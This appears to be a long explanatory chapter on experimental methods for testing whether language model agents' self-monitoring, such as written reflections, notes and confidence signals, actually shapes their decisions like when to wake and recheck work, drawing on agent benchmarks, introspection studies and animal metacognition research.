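The main world was a ring with five food sources and two predators, where the agent could move left, move right or stay put. In a harder version, the predators alternated between fast and slow phases, 30% of the food was poisonous but looked normal, and the agent's observations were noisy. Xie trained each kind of agent 20 times from different random starting points and scored it by food eaten per death.

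At first the modules were add-ons. The network received their outputs as extra inputs and could learn to use or ignore them.

| Agent | Standard world, 10,000 steps | Harder world, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Modules as add-ons | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| No modules | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| No modules, but a larger network | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| Modules trained on random targets | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Modules wired into decisions | Not tested | 1.08 |

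The add-on modules brought no significant benefit in any world or at either training length. Their outputs barely varied. Confidence can range from 0 to 1, but its standard deviation was below 0.006 in every run. In the run that Xie examined most closely, confidence stayed near 0.47 throughout, surprise didn't change when a predator caught the agent, and the discount on later rewards, which felt time adjusts, stayed between 0.99009 and 0.99027. This monitor's outputs were already so close to their averages that averaging or shuffling them would have changed almost nothing.

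### Measuring whether a decision depends on a signal

A signal that never moves might still matter if it did move. To check this, Xie changed one signal at a time by 0.5, recalculated the probabilities of the agent's actions, and measured how far they had shifted. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $P(a)$ is the normal probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ is its probability after the change, then

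$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose an agent normally wakes now with probability 0.2 and waits with probability 0.8, and lowering its confidence signal makes the two equally likely. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} \approx -0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193.$$

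When Xie changed the add-on agents' confidence signal by 0.5, the average divergence was below 0.00001. For the agent in this example, a divergence of about that size would move the chance of waking now from 20% to about 20.2%. The change was nearly 100 times the signal's largest standard deviation, so the agents seem to have ignored even extreme values.

However, this test could have missed any influence that passed through the network's earlier layers or built up in its memory. The add-on signals entered the network alongside the observations, but Xie describes recalculating only the policy head, the last part of the network, which picks the action. The flat outputs are separate evidence that the signals carried little information to the agent.

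The same test works on a language model agent if the experimenter runs many copies and counts the delays they choose. Small divergences mean little, because with two possible delays and 100 copies in each group, chance produces a divergence of about 0.01 even when the underlying distributions are identical. The divergence also doesn't show whether the agent wakes sooner or later when in doubt, so the experimenter has to look at the delays too.

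### Wiring the signals into decisions

Xie then gave the signals a more direct influence on the agent. Low confidence made the agent explore more, surprise triggered an exchange of information between the fast and slow parts of the network, and the self-model's forecast went directly into the policy head.

In the harder world, these agents did better than the add-on version in 13 of 20 paired runs, but the difference of 0.62 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$) fell just short of the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.06$). They were not significantly better than agents with no self-monitoring ($d = 0.15$, $p = 0.67$), and the larger network without modules scored slightly higher than either. Wiring in the forecast also doubled the policy head's inputs, so extra capacity could explain the improvement over the add-ons. Xie suggests a control that feeds the policy head random numbers instead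 of the forecast.

Xie thinks the wiring mainly undid some harm from the ignored modules, whose training may have competed with learning to survive. That is possible, but the harm wasn't statistically significant either ($d = 0.49$, $p = 0.14$).

These null results don't show that self-monitoring is useless. With 20 runs in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The 95% interval around $d = 0.15$ runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.8, so a considerable benefit is still possible. The worlds were also simple, and the monitors gave the policy no new information because they computed their signals from internal states it already used. Xie also tried the add-ons in a two-dimensional world, but it was a poor test of self-monitoring because agents of every kind had barely learned to survive, eating less than 0.06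 food items per death.

Xie's study shows that a self-monitor can learn its own task without affecting what the agent does. The self-monitoring modules' prediction errors fell during training, and the self-model learned that the slow parts of the network were easier to predict than the fast ones. Finding a self-monitor in an agent's architecture diagram is therefore weak evidence that the agent's schedule depends on it.

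### Reflection against another try

Self-monitoring in language model agents usually takes the form of text. In Reflexion, a widely used method, an agent writes down what went wrong after a failed attempt and reads this reflection before trying again. If the next attempt succeeds, it might have done so without the reflection.

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared reflection, using the Reflexion method, with plain retrying. Three models had up to six attempts at browser and online shopping tasks, and both versions of each agent shared a first attempt. Reflexion did better than plain retrying in four of the six combinations of model and task set, and worse in two. Its largest gain was with GPT-5.4 nano on the shopping tasks, where the success rate was 55% with Reflexion and 39% with plain retrying (95% interval for the gain: 8 to 25 points). With GLM-4.7-FlashX on the same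 tasks, the success rate was 46% with Reflexion and 50% with plain retrying.

Bai and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write reflections after each failure but hid them from some later attempts. On household tasks, the agent succeeded 76.1% of the time when it always saw its reflections, 81.3% when each attempt had a one-in-four chance of going without them, and 74.6% when it had none. It solved 15 tasks only with constant reflections and 13 only without any. They conclude that reflection helps some attempts and misdirects others. That is plausible, but two sets of retries without reflections would also succeed on partly different tasks, so the comparison needs a second set of those retries.

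A second attempt can make reflection look effective even when a model repeats the same mistakes. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychological test, then replace the invalid ones. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But the scoring kept every earlier success, so the share could not fall, and the 44% average includes plain retrying as well as reflection. Failed replacements had the same kind of fault as before in 89% of cases with plain retrying and about 84% with the three kinds of reflection.

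Reflections also use tokens that could go toward more attempts. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counted every token that seven methods used on mathematics questions. The baseline used the same number of tokens to answer each question several times and kept the most common answer. No method reliably beat this baseline in any of 36 comparisons on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Ten comparisons showed reliably worse results than the baseline, and in all ten the model inspected its own output. In the largest model, the gap nearly closed for methods that chose among the model's own answers, but methods that rewrote them still trailed by 3.6 to 10.1 points. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results may not carry over to the models behind today's agents.

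Mirzaei also found a signal much like Xie's flat confidence signal. Under Reflexion, a model retries only if it judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged every answer right, although 26% were wrong on one question set and 54% on the other, so it never retried. In a pilot for *ReFlect* (2026), models filled in a checklist about their progress as they worked. The checklist changed the approach in 1 of 60 runs with Qwen and none of 60 with Llama, and much of the text was boilerplate. A self-paced agent that writes "on track" before every delay may likewise have a monitor whose output never changes.

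How often an agent reflects may also matter. In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent scored 55.76 without reflection, 55.15 with it, and 56.36 when it reflected only at the most critical steps. But a setting in between scored 52.12, lower than a setting with more reflection. Differences of a point or less could also easily be due to chance.

Bai and colleagues' own method comes closer to self-scheduling. After each failure, a language model divides the remaining attempts among several possible approaches. This beat plain retrying in all six combinations, by 1.6 to 17 points, and the interval excluded zero in four. To test whether the gain comes from the model's judgement of its own failures, one would compare its division of attempts with a random division and with a division from another run of the same task.

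Task success may be the wrong measure for a scheduler. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026) reports that reflection substantially changed how the agents worked but only modestly improved their output. An agent's waits are part of how it works, so they could depend on reflection even if its success rate doesn't.

### Scrambled and false reflections

*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the content of reflections can help. They had Qwen3-8B reflect on its attempts at a set of problems, then trained it to answer as it would after reading those reflections. They repeated the training with several kinds of altered reflection and tested each model, without reflections, on competition mathematics (AIME'24) and online shopping (WebShop).

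| Reflections used in training | Mathematics | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, on the same problem | 73.3% | 64.7% |
| From another problem, equal length | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| Its own, with the words shuffled | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own, with the sentences reordered | 66.8% | 56.1% |
| The same general advice every time | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Only whether the attempt was right | 67.2% | 56.8% |
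| None | 65.8% | 54.2% |

Extra text can't explain the benefit, because reflections from another problem were about as long and hardly helped. But the useful content may have been about the problem rather than the model. In one example, the reflection works out the area of a triangle and includes the answer. Swapping reflections between two attempts at the same problem would help separate knowledge of the problem from knowledge of the attempt. Reordering the sentences removed nearly all of the benefit, which is odd because a short list of advice should be almost as useful in a different order.

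Self-monitoring can improve an agent's results even when its diagnoses are chosen at random. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B forecast whether deaths in an armed conflict would rise sharply. A monitor diagnosed the kind of uncertainty in each forecast, such as conflicting sources, and each diagnosis led to a different action. On a scale from 0 to 1 that balances missed escalations against false alarms, the forecasts scored 0.278 without the monitor, 0.379 with it, and 0.338 with randomly chosen diagnoses. The random diagnoses therefore produced more than half of the improvement.

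When the monitor made real diagnoses but every kind of uncertainty led to the same action, the score was only 0.304. Nemkova and Indukuri therefore credit the variety of actions. Their data don't show whether correct diagnoses also helped, because the 95% interval for the difference between real and random diagnoses runs from −0.027 to +0.116. The random version also never gave the diagnosis "confident", which let the real monitor stop without further action. Shuffling the real diagnoses among the cases would have kept the real monitor's mix of diagnoses.

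İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, requires a self-repair method to beat first plain retrying and then a placebo that looks the same but lacks the useful content. On 40 hard programming tasks, a small model given four attempts per task solved 10 with real information about its errors and 12 with the placebo. İşcan doesn't take this as proof that the two are equivalent, and 40 tasks are far too few to prove it.

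Removing an agent's self-monitoring and scrambling it can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that learn from full records of earlier runs, from short written lessons, or from both. One system, ReasoningBank, stores only lessons. Removing them lowered its success on web tasks, which would normally suggest that the agent was using what it had learned. But when the researchers corrupted the lessons, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols, success barely fell and sometimes rose. The agent apparently benefited from having some text in that part of its prompt. In systems that kept full records, swapping those records for unrelated ones seriously hurt performance on most tasks, so agents can use past experience when it is recorded in detail.

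### Editing a self-paced agent's notes

A self-paced agent keeps its notes as text, so an experimenter can edit them without access to the model's weights. This test replaces the notes but lets the agent choose its wake times, unlike a yoked schedule, which replaces the times. *ReflCtrl* (2025) suppresses reflection in a different way, by changing a model's internal activations.

Suppose the build-watching agent is about to choose its second delay. The progress bar stands at 10%, and its latest note reads: "Two repairs failed. I doubt that this one fixes the cause." The experimenter saves the run at this point and starts 50 copies with each of these versions:

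- the original note
- no note, and no mention of one in the prompt
- a middling note that is the same for every run
- the agent's own note from an earlier wake-up
- a confident note from another run at the same point in the same build
- text of equal length about something unrelated

Suppose the copies with the original note typically wait 10 minutes. If the copies with the confident note wait 40 minutes, the content of the note affects the delay. If the copies without a note wait 40 minutes but all the others wait about 10, the agent needs only some text in that place, as ReasoningBank seemed to. If all the copies wait about 10 minutes, this note has no visible effect on the delay.

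The edit has to come before the model starts thinking about the delay, so changing the reason that Claude Code prints beside a delay would be too late. The note also shouldn't mention waiting, because a phrase like "check again soon" is an instruction. As in the audit of a harness, the experimenter should record the delay the model requests, not the actual wait.

The wording of a note can itself affect the agent's behavior. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small agents repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and attributes much of the effect to copying the failed call's wording. Using a neutral message padded to the same length left this estimate largely intact, so length wasn't the explanation. Either all the relevant versions of a note should quote the failed command or none should, because if only one does, the agent may run that command again and change its schedule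 as a result.

An agent that shortens its wait after reading about two failed repairs may be responding to the task rather than to its own doubt, because the failures are also a reason to expect this build to stop early. Editing only the statement of doubt, and keeping the number of failures the same, reduces this problem.

### When the agent rebuilds the monitor

The agent may also choose the same delay without its notes because it can get the same information elsewhere. The two failed repairs are still in its transcript, and a capable model can use them to reach the same low confidence estimate. The ablation then leaves the delay unchanged even though the agent monitors itself.

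Models can often detect errors without a separate monitor. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) showed five models their own earlier answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions and let them revise. The models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. Their accuracy hardly improved, because they often replaced one wrong answer with another or changed a right one to a wrong one. Detecting an error could still be enough for scheduling, because an agent that suspects its repair is wrong can check the build early without knowing how to fix it.

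Agents also appear to fall back on other information. Zhao and colleagues measured which parts of the prompt influenced one model's output and found that the record of the current run had the most influence in the later layers. On two sets of factual questions, emptying or scrambling the agent's stored experience changed its scores by at most five points out of 100, probably because the model could already answer many of the questions without it. DeepSeek-R1 likewise seemed to use its earlier reasoning to reject Wu's false claims about its choices.

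An experimenter can test for compensation by removing the notes and the transcript separately and together. In place of the transcript, the agent would get a neutral summary of the build with nothing about its errors or doubts. Suppose these are the shares of copies that choose the 40-minute wait:

| | Original notes | No notes |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 20% | 22% |
| Neutral summary | 21% | 60% |

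Removing the notes changes the share by only 2 points when the agent has the full transcript, but by 39 points when it has the neutral summary instead. The agent can get the information from either the notes or the transcript, and its waits change much only when it loses both. The summary has to keep everything relevant about the build, or the agent may change its wait because it knows less about the task.

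A false note can also test for compensation. If the transcript shows two failed repairs and the note claims there were none, an agent that relies on its notes will wait longer, while one that checks the transcript won't. The conflict may also make the agent suspicious, so a note that differs subtly in confidence is better than one that is obviously false.

Agents can also compensate during training. Xie removed the modules before training, so those agents had up to 50,000 steps to learn to work without them. The results can show whether an agent needs a module to learn the task, but Xie would have to disable the module after training to test whether an agent trained with it has come to rely on it. With a language model agent, an experimenter usually removes the notes while the agent is running, which leaves only the information in its context and what it learned earlier.

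If removing both the notes and the transcript doesn't change the agent's delays, the experimenter should try the same edits on a simple scheduler that calculates each delay from the confidence stated in the note. If its delays don't change either, the edits probably never reached the scheduling decision, and the real agent's unchanged delays aren't evidence of a fixed pattern.

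## Testing whether the agent responds to its own state

Even when an agent's waits depend on its notes, it may be responding to the difficulty of the task rather than to its own doubt. Psychologists have the same problem when they study animals, which can't report what they know, and many of their experimental designs also work for agents that schedule themselves.

### Monkeys that decline a test

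In an opt-out test, an animal can decline a trial instead of risking a mistake. Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, had them pick it out of a set. On some trials they could skip the memory test and take a less preferred food. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox, the monkeys forgot more and declined more tests after longer delays, but their accuracy stayed high when they could decline.

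A monkey could learn to decline memory tests whenever the delay was long, but that rule wouldn't improve its accuracy on the long-delay tests it did take. Suppose that after a long delay it remembers half the pictures and guesses among four for the rest. It gets 62.5% right if it takes every test, and if it declines half of them at random, it still gets 62.5% of the remaining tests right. Its accuracy rises only if it tends to decline the tests it would fail.

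Critics, including the psychologist Le Pelley, have proposed that the animals simply learn from rewards. Hard-looking trials often end without food, while declining a trial always earns some, so an animal can learn to avoid hard-looking trials without monitoring itself. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports that researchers responded by switching to new tasks and pictures, and by holding back rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials so the monkeys couldn't easily link a reward to a particular choice. Subias and colleagues describe a consensus that simple associative learning can't fully explain the results.

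An animal can't judge a test by how hard it looks if it must choose whether to take the test before seeing it. Brown used this design in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks* and found that the monkeys' choices still varied with the difficulty of the coming test. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) showed monkeys five pictures in sequence and asked which of two had come first. When the two had appeared close together in the sequence, the monkeys made more mistakes and declined more often, although nothing in the pictures themselves indicated the difficulty.

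An animal may also decline by default, because no answer attracts it strongly enough. Kornell, Son and Terrace avoided this problem by having monkeys answer first and then touch a high-confidence or low-confidence icon. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects that an animal might feel anxious or sense a risk, and react to that, without being aware of what it knows. The psychologist Josef Perner distinguishes being uncertain from knowing that one is uncertain. Hampton (2019) replies that some monkey metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private mental states. This dispute matters less for a scheduler, because an anxiety-like signal that tracked the agent's errors and shortened its waits would already count as monitoring.

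In animal studies, *time wagering* measures confidence by how long an animal is willing to wait for a possible reward after making a choice. A longer wait presumably means more confidence. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports that, for all four monkeys tested, waiting time was related to whether the choice was correct, in both a memory task and a perception task.

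### Opt-out tests for language models

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, adapts the animal tests to avoid relying on models' descriptions of themselves. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate does on similar questions. It then either answers each new question itself or hands it to the teammate, trying to maximise the team's score. Ackerman gave each of 17 models all the questions beforehand to find out which ones it got wrong.

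A model could do well by delegating whatever looks hard to anyone. Ackerman used partial correlations to control for this. Let $x$ be whether the model was right beforehand, $y$ whether it chooses to answer, and $z$ how easy the question looks. The correlation between $x$ and $y$ that remains after accounting for $z$ is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

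A correlation between a model's choices and its correctness can be explained entirely by how easy the questions appear, without self-knowledge. For example, if that correlation is 0.3, and apparent ease ($z$) correlates with correctness at 0.5 and with the choices at 0.6, the numerator of the partial correlation is $0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0$. Ackerman's measures of $z$ included topic, question length and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

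Many models still showed a significant correlation, but it never exceeded 0.3. Using the spread of a model's answer probabilities instead of its correctness raised the highest correlation to nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better. The most recent ones tested date from August 2025, so current models may do better still.

Apparent difficulty often predicted the model's choices at least as well as its own record, and sometimes it misled the model. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

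A model can also have a useful signal of its own uncertainty but act on it at the wrong threshold. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the project, found that Grok 3 delegated too much and GPT-4.1 too little, though both had some ability to tell which questions they would get wrong. Similarly, an agent that always wakes too early may still wake even earlier when it has reason to doubt its work.

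In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and has to give a different one without seeing the first. To succeed, it has to anticipate what it would normally say. Some answers change because the prompt is different, so as a control, Ackerman told the models instead that their answer had been lost. If $c$ is the share of answers that change in the game and $c_0$ the share that change under this neutral message, the score is $(c - c_0)/(1 - c_0)$. The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only ones whose success on both question sets couldn't be explained by random choice, picking implausible options or added noise.

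### What withdrawn answers can show

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery asks models to judge an answer after giving it. Cacioli gave 20 models 524 items across six areas, such as attention and social reasoning. In five of the areas, the model then had to keep or withdraw each answer, and bet on it or decline to bet. The main measure is

$$\Delta_{\text{withdraw}} = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right}).$$

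A model that withdraws half its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores +40 points. A model that keeps everything or withdraws everything scores 0.

| Model | Withdraw delta (points) | Answered directly when it could ask for a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +39.4 | 98.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +31.6 | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | +27.9 | 98.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +10.9 | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 | At least 97% |

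Eight models averaged +15 or more. Five, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept nearly all their answers. Cacioli classifies these five as consistent with monitoring without control, but a model that keeps every answer shows no evidence of monitoring either. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although almost all were right.

The hint results, from the sixth area, are also weaker evidence of poor control than they seem. A right answer earned full credit without a hint and half credit with one, so a model should skip the hint whenever it has at least an even chance of being right without it. Sonnet scored 0.91 out of 1 on these items, and perfect use of hints could have raised that by at most about 0.05.

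The withdraw delta doesn't distinguish self-knowledge from the ability to recognize hard questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 45 of the 50 easy-looking ones right and 25 of the 50 hard-looking ones right. If it withdraws every answer to a hard-looking question, it withdraws 25 of its 30 wrong answers and 25 of its 70 right ones. Its delta is +48 points, higher than Sonnet's, but anyone who could spot a hard question could pick the same answers to withdraw.

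On six trick questions designed to catch a shallow strategy, 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong, then kept and bet on every answer. Judging by appearances would produce this result, but so would a faulty internal signal. Cacioli also ran each item only once per model, and moving the cut-offs between groups by five points reclassifies about half the models.

A general tendency to say yes can also pass for self-knowledge. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models factual questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its performance 91% of the time. But it claimed to know about 97% of the questions it got right and also 88% of the ones it got wrong. Park and colleagues' measure corrects for this:

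$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Here a hit is a "yes" to a question the model gets right, and a false alarm is a "yes" to one it gets wrong. Gemini's $d'$ is 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both of those had lower raw agreement.

### Whether confidence causes the choice

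In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) went beyond correlations to test whether a model's confidence affects what it does. They had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave its chosen answer as a measure of confidence. Then they repeated the questions with an option to abstain. A 10-point rise in the earlier confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

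They estimated difficulty from GPT-4o's own success rate over 20 runs with the options in different orders. Once the statistical model included confidence, the difficulty estimate added almost nothing. GPT-4o's choices therefore seem to depend more on its confidence in the particular attempt than on how hard the question usually is for it.

To test causation, the researchers changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, while it read the question. They computed the average difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence trials, then added it to the model's activity or subtracted it. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they shifted its activity strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they shifted it strongly towards high confidence.

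However, Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's best answer and the option to abstain, so the added activity may have suppressed the abstain option directly. Animal studies have a similar problem, since an animal may decline only because no answer attracts it. In their statistical analysis, shifted confidence accounts for about two-thirds of the effect and a changed decision rule for a quarter, but the measure of confidence also includes the probability of abstaining. Ackerman's result is harder to explain this way, because models could still succeed when they produced only the decision to answer or delegate.

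The steering results also show that a signal can strongly affect behaviour without being very informative. When steered toward low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of questions and got 59% of those right. When steered toward high confidence, it answered 93% and got 54% of those right. If the answers it gave under low-confidence steering stayed the same, it got about 51% of the additional questions right, so those questions were only slightly harder for it.

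### Could another model predict it equally well?

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the standard test for privileged access, which comes from Binder and colleagues. Researchers train one model to predict its own behaviour, train a second model on the same data to predict the first model's behaviour, and compare their accuracy. If the second model is just as accurate, the first needs no private information to predict itself.

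Binder and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction, but it has at least two other possible explanations. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues argue that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could also simulate its answer internally and then report a property of it. An agent could likewise predict that it will wait 40 minutes by running through the choice in advance, without assessing its confidence. *Can LLMs Introspect?* therefore requires evidence of both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning computation about the model's own processing.

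Results since then conflict. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that trained models explained their own internal workings better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for self-explanations in every model family they tested, including Gemma 3, which writes no reasoning beforehand that could have given it extra information. But in *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each model's answers, and each predicted the effects on the other's answers as well as the other model did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that Song and colleagues found models no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than that of other models.

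In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues combined cross-prediction with a change to the model's internal state. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B factual questions, many accompanied by false claims, such as that the capital of France is New York. They decoded the models' internal activity into text to measure how strongly each model represented the true and the false answer, then sorted the strengths into low, medium and high.

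Each model then received 30 labelled questions and had to label new ones, without an explanation of what the labels measured. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On questions where the two models' internal levels differed, each predicted its own levels better than the other's.

Next, the researchers inserted activity representing the false answer without changing the text. Gemma's predictions of "high" for that answer rose from 17% to 47%, and its predictions of "low" fell from 54% to 20%. An observer with only the text would have no reason to change its prediction. Inserting activity for an unrelated answer had little effect, so general disruption doesn't explain the shift.

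This is good evidence that internal states can change what a model reports about itself. But the inserted activity might have worked like a stronger mention of New York in the question, which the model then processed as part of its input. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues acknowledge that confirming a separate second-order mechanism would require analyzing more closely how the model produces its reports.

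Llama also showed a sign of control, since it followed the instruction for handling conflicts more closely when the internal conflict between the two answers was stronger. When told to trust the user, it adopted the false claim in 39% of cases with low conflict and 53% with high conflict. When told to trust its own knowledge, it adopted the claim in 11% of cases with low conflict and 7% with high conflict.

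The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed and the evidence for control as even weaker, because models often don't use their monitoring signals to regulate their behavior. It also notes that all the evidence from inside models concerns bare models rather than agents.

### Two agents with opposite weaknesses

A scheduling test can distinguish an agent's self-knowledge from task difficulty that both agents share by using two agents that fail on different tasks. All the numbers in this test are invented.

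Agents A and B use different models but have the same harness and instructions. In earlier runs, A usually failed the repairs in set X and B usually failed those in set Y. After each new repair, the agent chooses whether to wake early and recheck its work or sleep until the build ends. Builds in the two sets take equally long and show the same progress bar. The table gives the share of repairs that each agent rechecks under three possible outcomes.

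| Outcome | A on X | A on Y | B on X | B on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent rechecks its own weak set more | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Both recheck X more | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Both recheck X more, but A more strongly | 70% | 20% | 45% | 35% |

Shared difficulty can't explain the first outcome, because X would have to look harder than Y to one agent and easier to the other. It can explain the second. The third is a trap for an experimenter who looks only at the difference between the agents:

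$$I = (A_X - A_Y) - (B_X - B_Y).$$

$I$ is 80 points in the first outcome, 0 in the second and 40 in the third. But the 40 could arise because X looks harder to both agents and A reacts more strongly to apparent difficulty. The experimenter can rule out that explanation only if B rechecks Y more than X.

The experimenter should run each task several times before assigning it to a set, because a single failure may be bad luck. About 25 tasks in each set would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as 60% versus 20%.

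Even a full reversal could have another explanation, because A's transcripts for set X will probably contain more failed commands, and A could be responding to those, which any reader could count. One remedy, taken from Brown's monkey experiments, is to have A set its recheck time before it starts the repair. Another is to give A's transcripts and past results to a second model and have it predict which repairs are wrong. Suppose A rechecks 60% of its wrong repairs and 20% of its right ones, for a $d'$ of 1.1, while the observer flags 50% and 25%, for a $d'$ of 0.67. A then has some information that the observer lacks or can't use. If the observer also reaches 1.1, the comparison gives no evidence of privileged access. Because of Song and colleagues' point about similarity, the observers should include a model closely related to A's.

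Trained habits could also produce the reversal by coincidence. If two agents each had an arbitrary habit of rechecking one of two sets more, the predicted pattern would appear a quarter of the time. With six agents, each weak on a different one of six sets, the chance that every agent rechecks its own weak set most would be $1/6^6$, or about 1 in 47,000. Related models share habits, so the real chance could be higher.

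The cleanest version of this test gives two copies of one model different weaknesses. The experimenter invents two software libraries and trains each copy to use a different one, with no examples of rechecking in the training data. Both copies start with the same habits, and neither can have read about its past performance with the libraries, because they are newly invented. Park and colleagues used a similar control, teaching models invented facts and then testing whether the models could identify which ones they had learned. To keep a copy from judging by the familiarity of a library's name, its training text should mention both libraries equally often but explain only one.

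With an open-weight model, the experimenter could also change the agent's internal confidence just before it chooses a delay. The experimenter should derive the change from contrasts between right and wrong repairs, because a change derived from long and short delays may alter the delay directly. The experimenter should also ask the agent how long the build will take. If that estimate shifts along with the delay, the change may have affected how the agent interprets the task.

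### When the agent remembers its failures

An agent with memory files may recheck set X because its notes list six failed repairs there. This self-knowledge comes from records, but it would produce the same reversal as a current sense of doubt.

Erasing the notes separates the two. If A then rechecks both sets 40% of the time, the notes caused the difference. If it still rechecks X at 55% and Y at 25%, most of the pattern comes from elsewhere. Giving A the notes from B, edited to look like its own, is a stronger test, because an agent that relies on its records will start rechecking Y more. But clearing the files doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Ackerman acknowledges that developers may have trained some models on which kinds of questions they tend to get wrong, and the invented libraries are the best protection against that.

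Researchers disagree about whether self-knowledge drawn from records counts as metacognition. Subias and colleagues note that people may also rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge, so it may be unfair to disqualify an animal for doing so. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that metacognition may belong to the whole system, including its notes and checks, and not just to the model. But an agent that relies on notes anyone could read fails the test of privileged access, so it is monitoring itself only in the weak sense, like reading a budget counter.

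The difference between records and a current signal matters when the agent attempts a new kind of repair. Its notes then contain nothing useful, so it would have a reason of its own to wake early only if it had some current sign that the repair was wrong.
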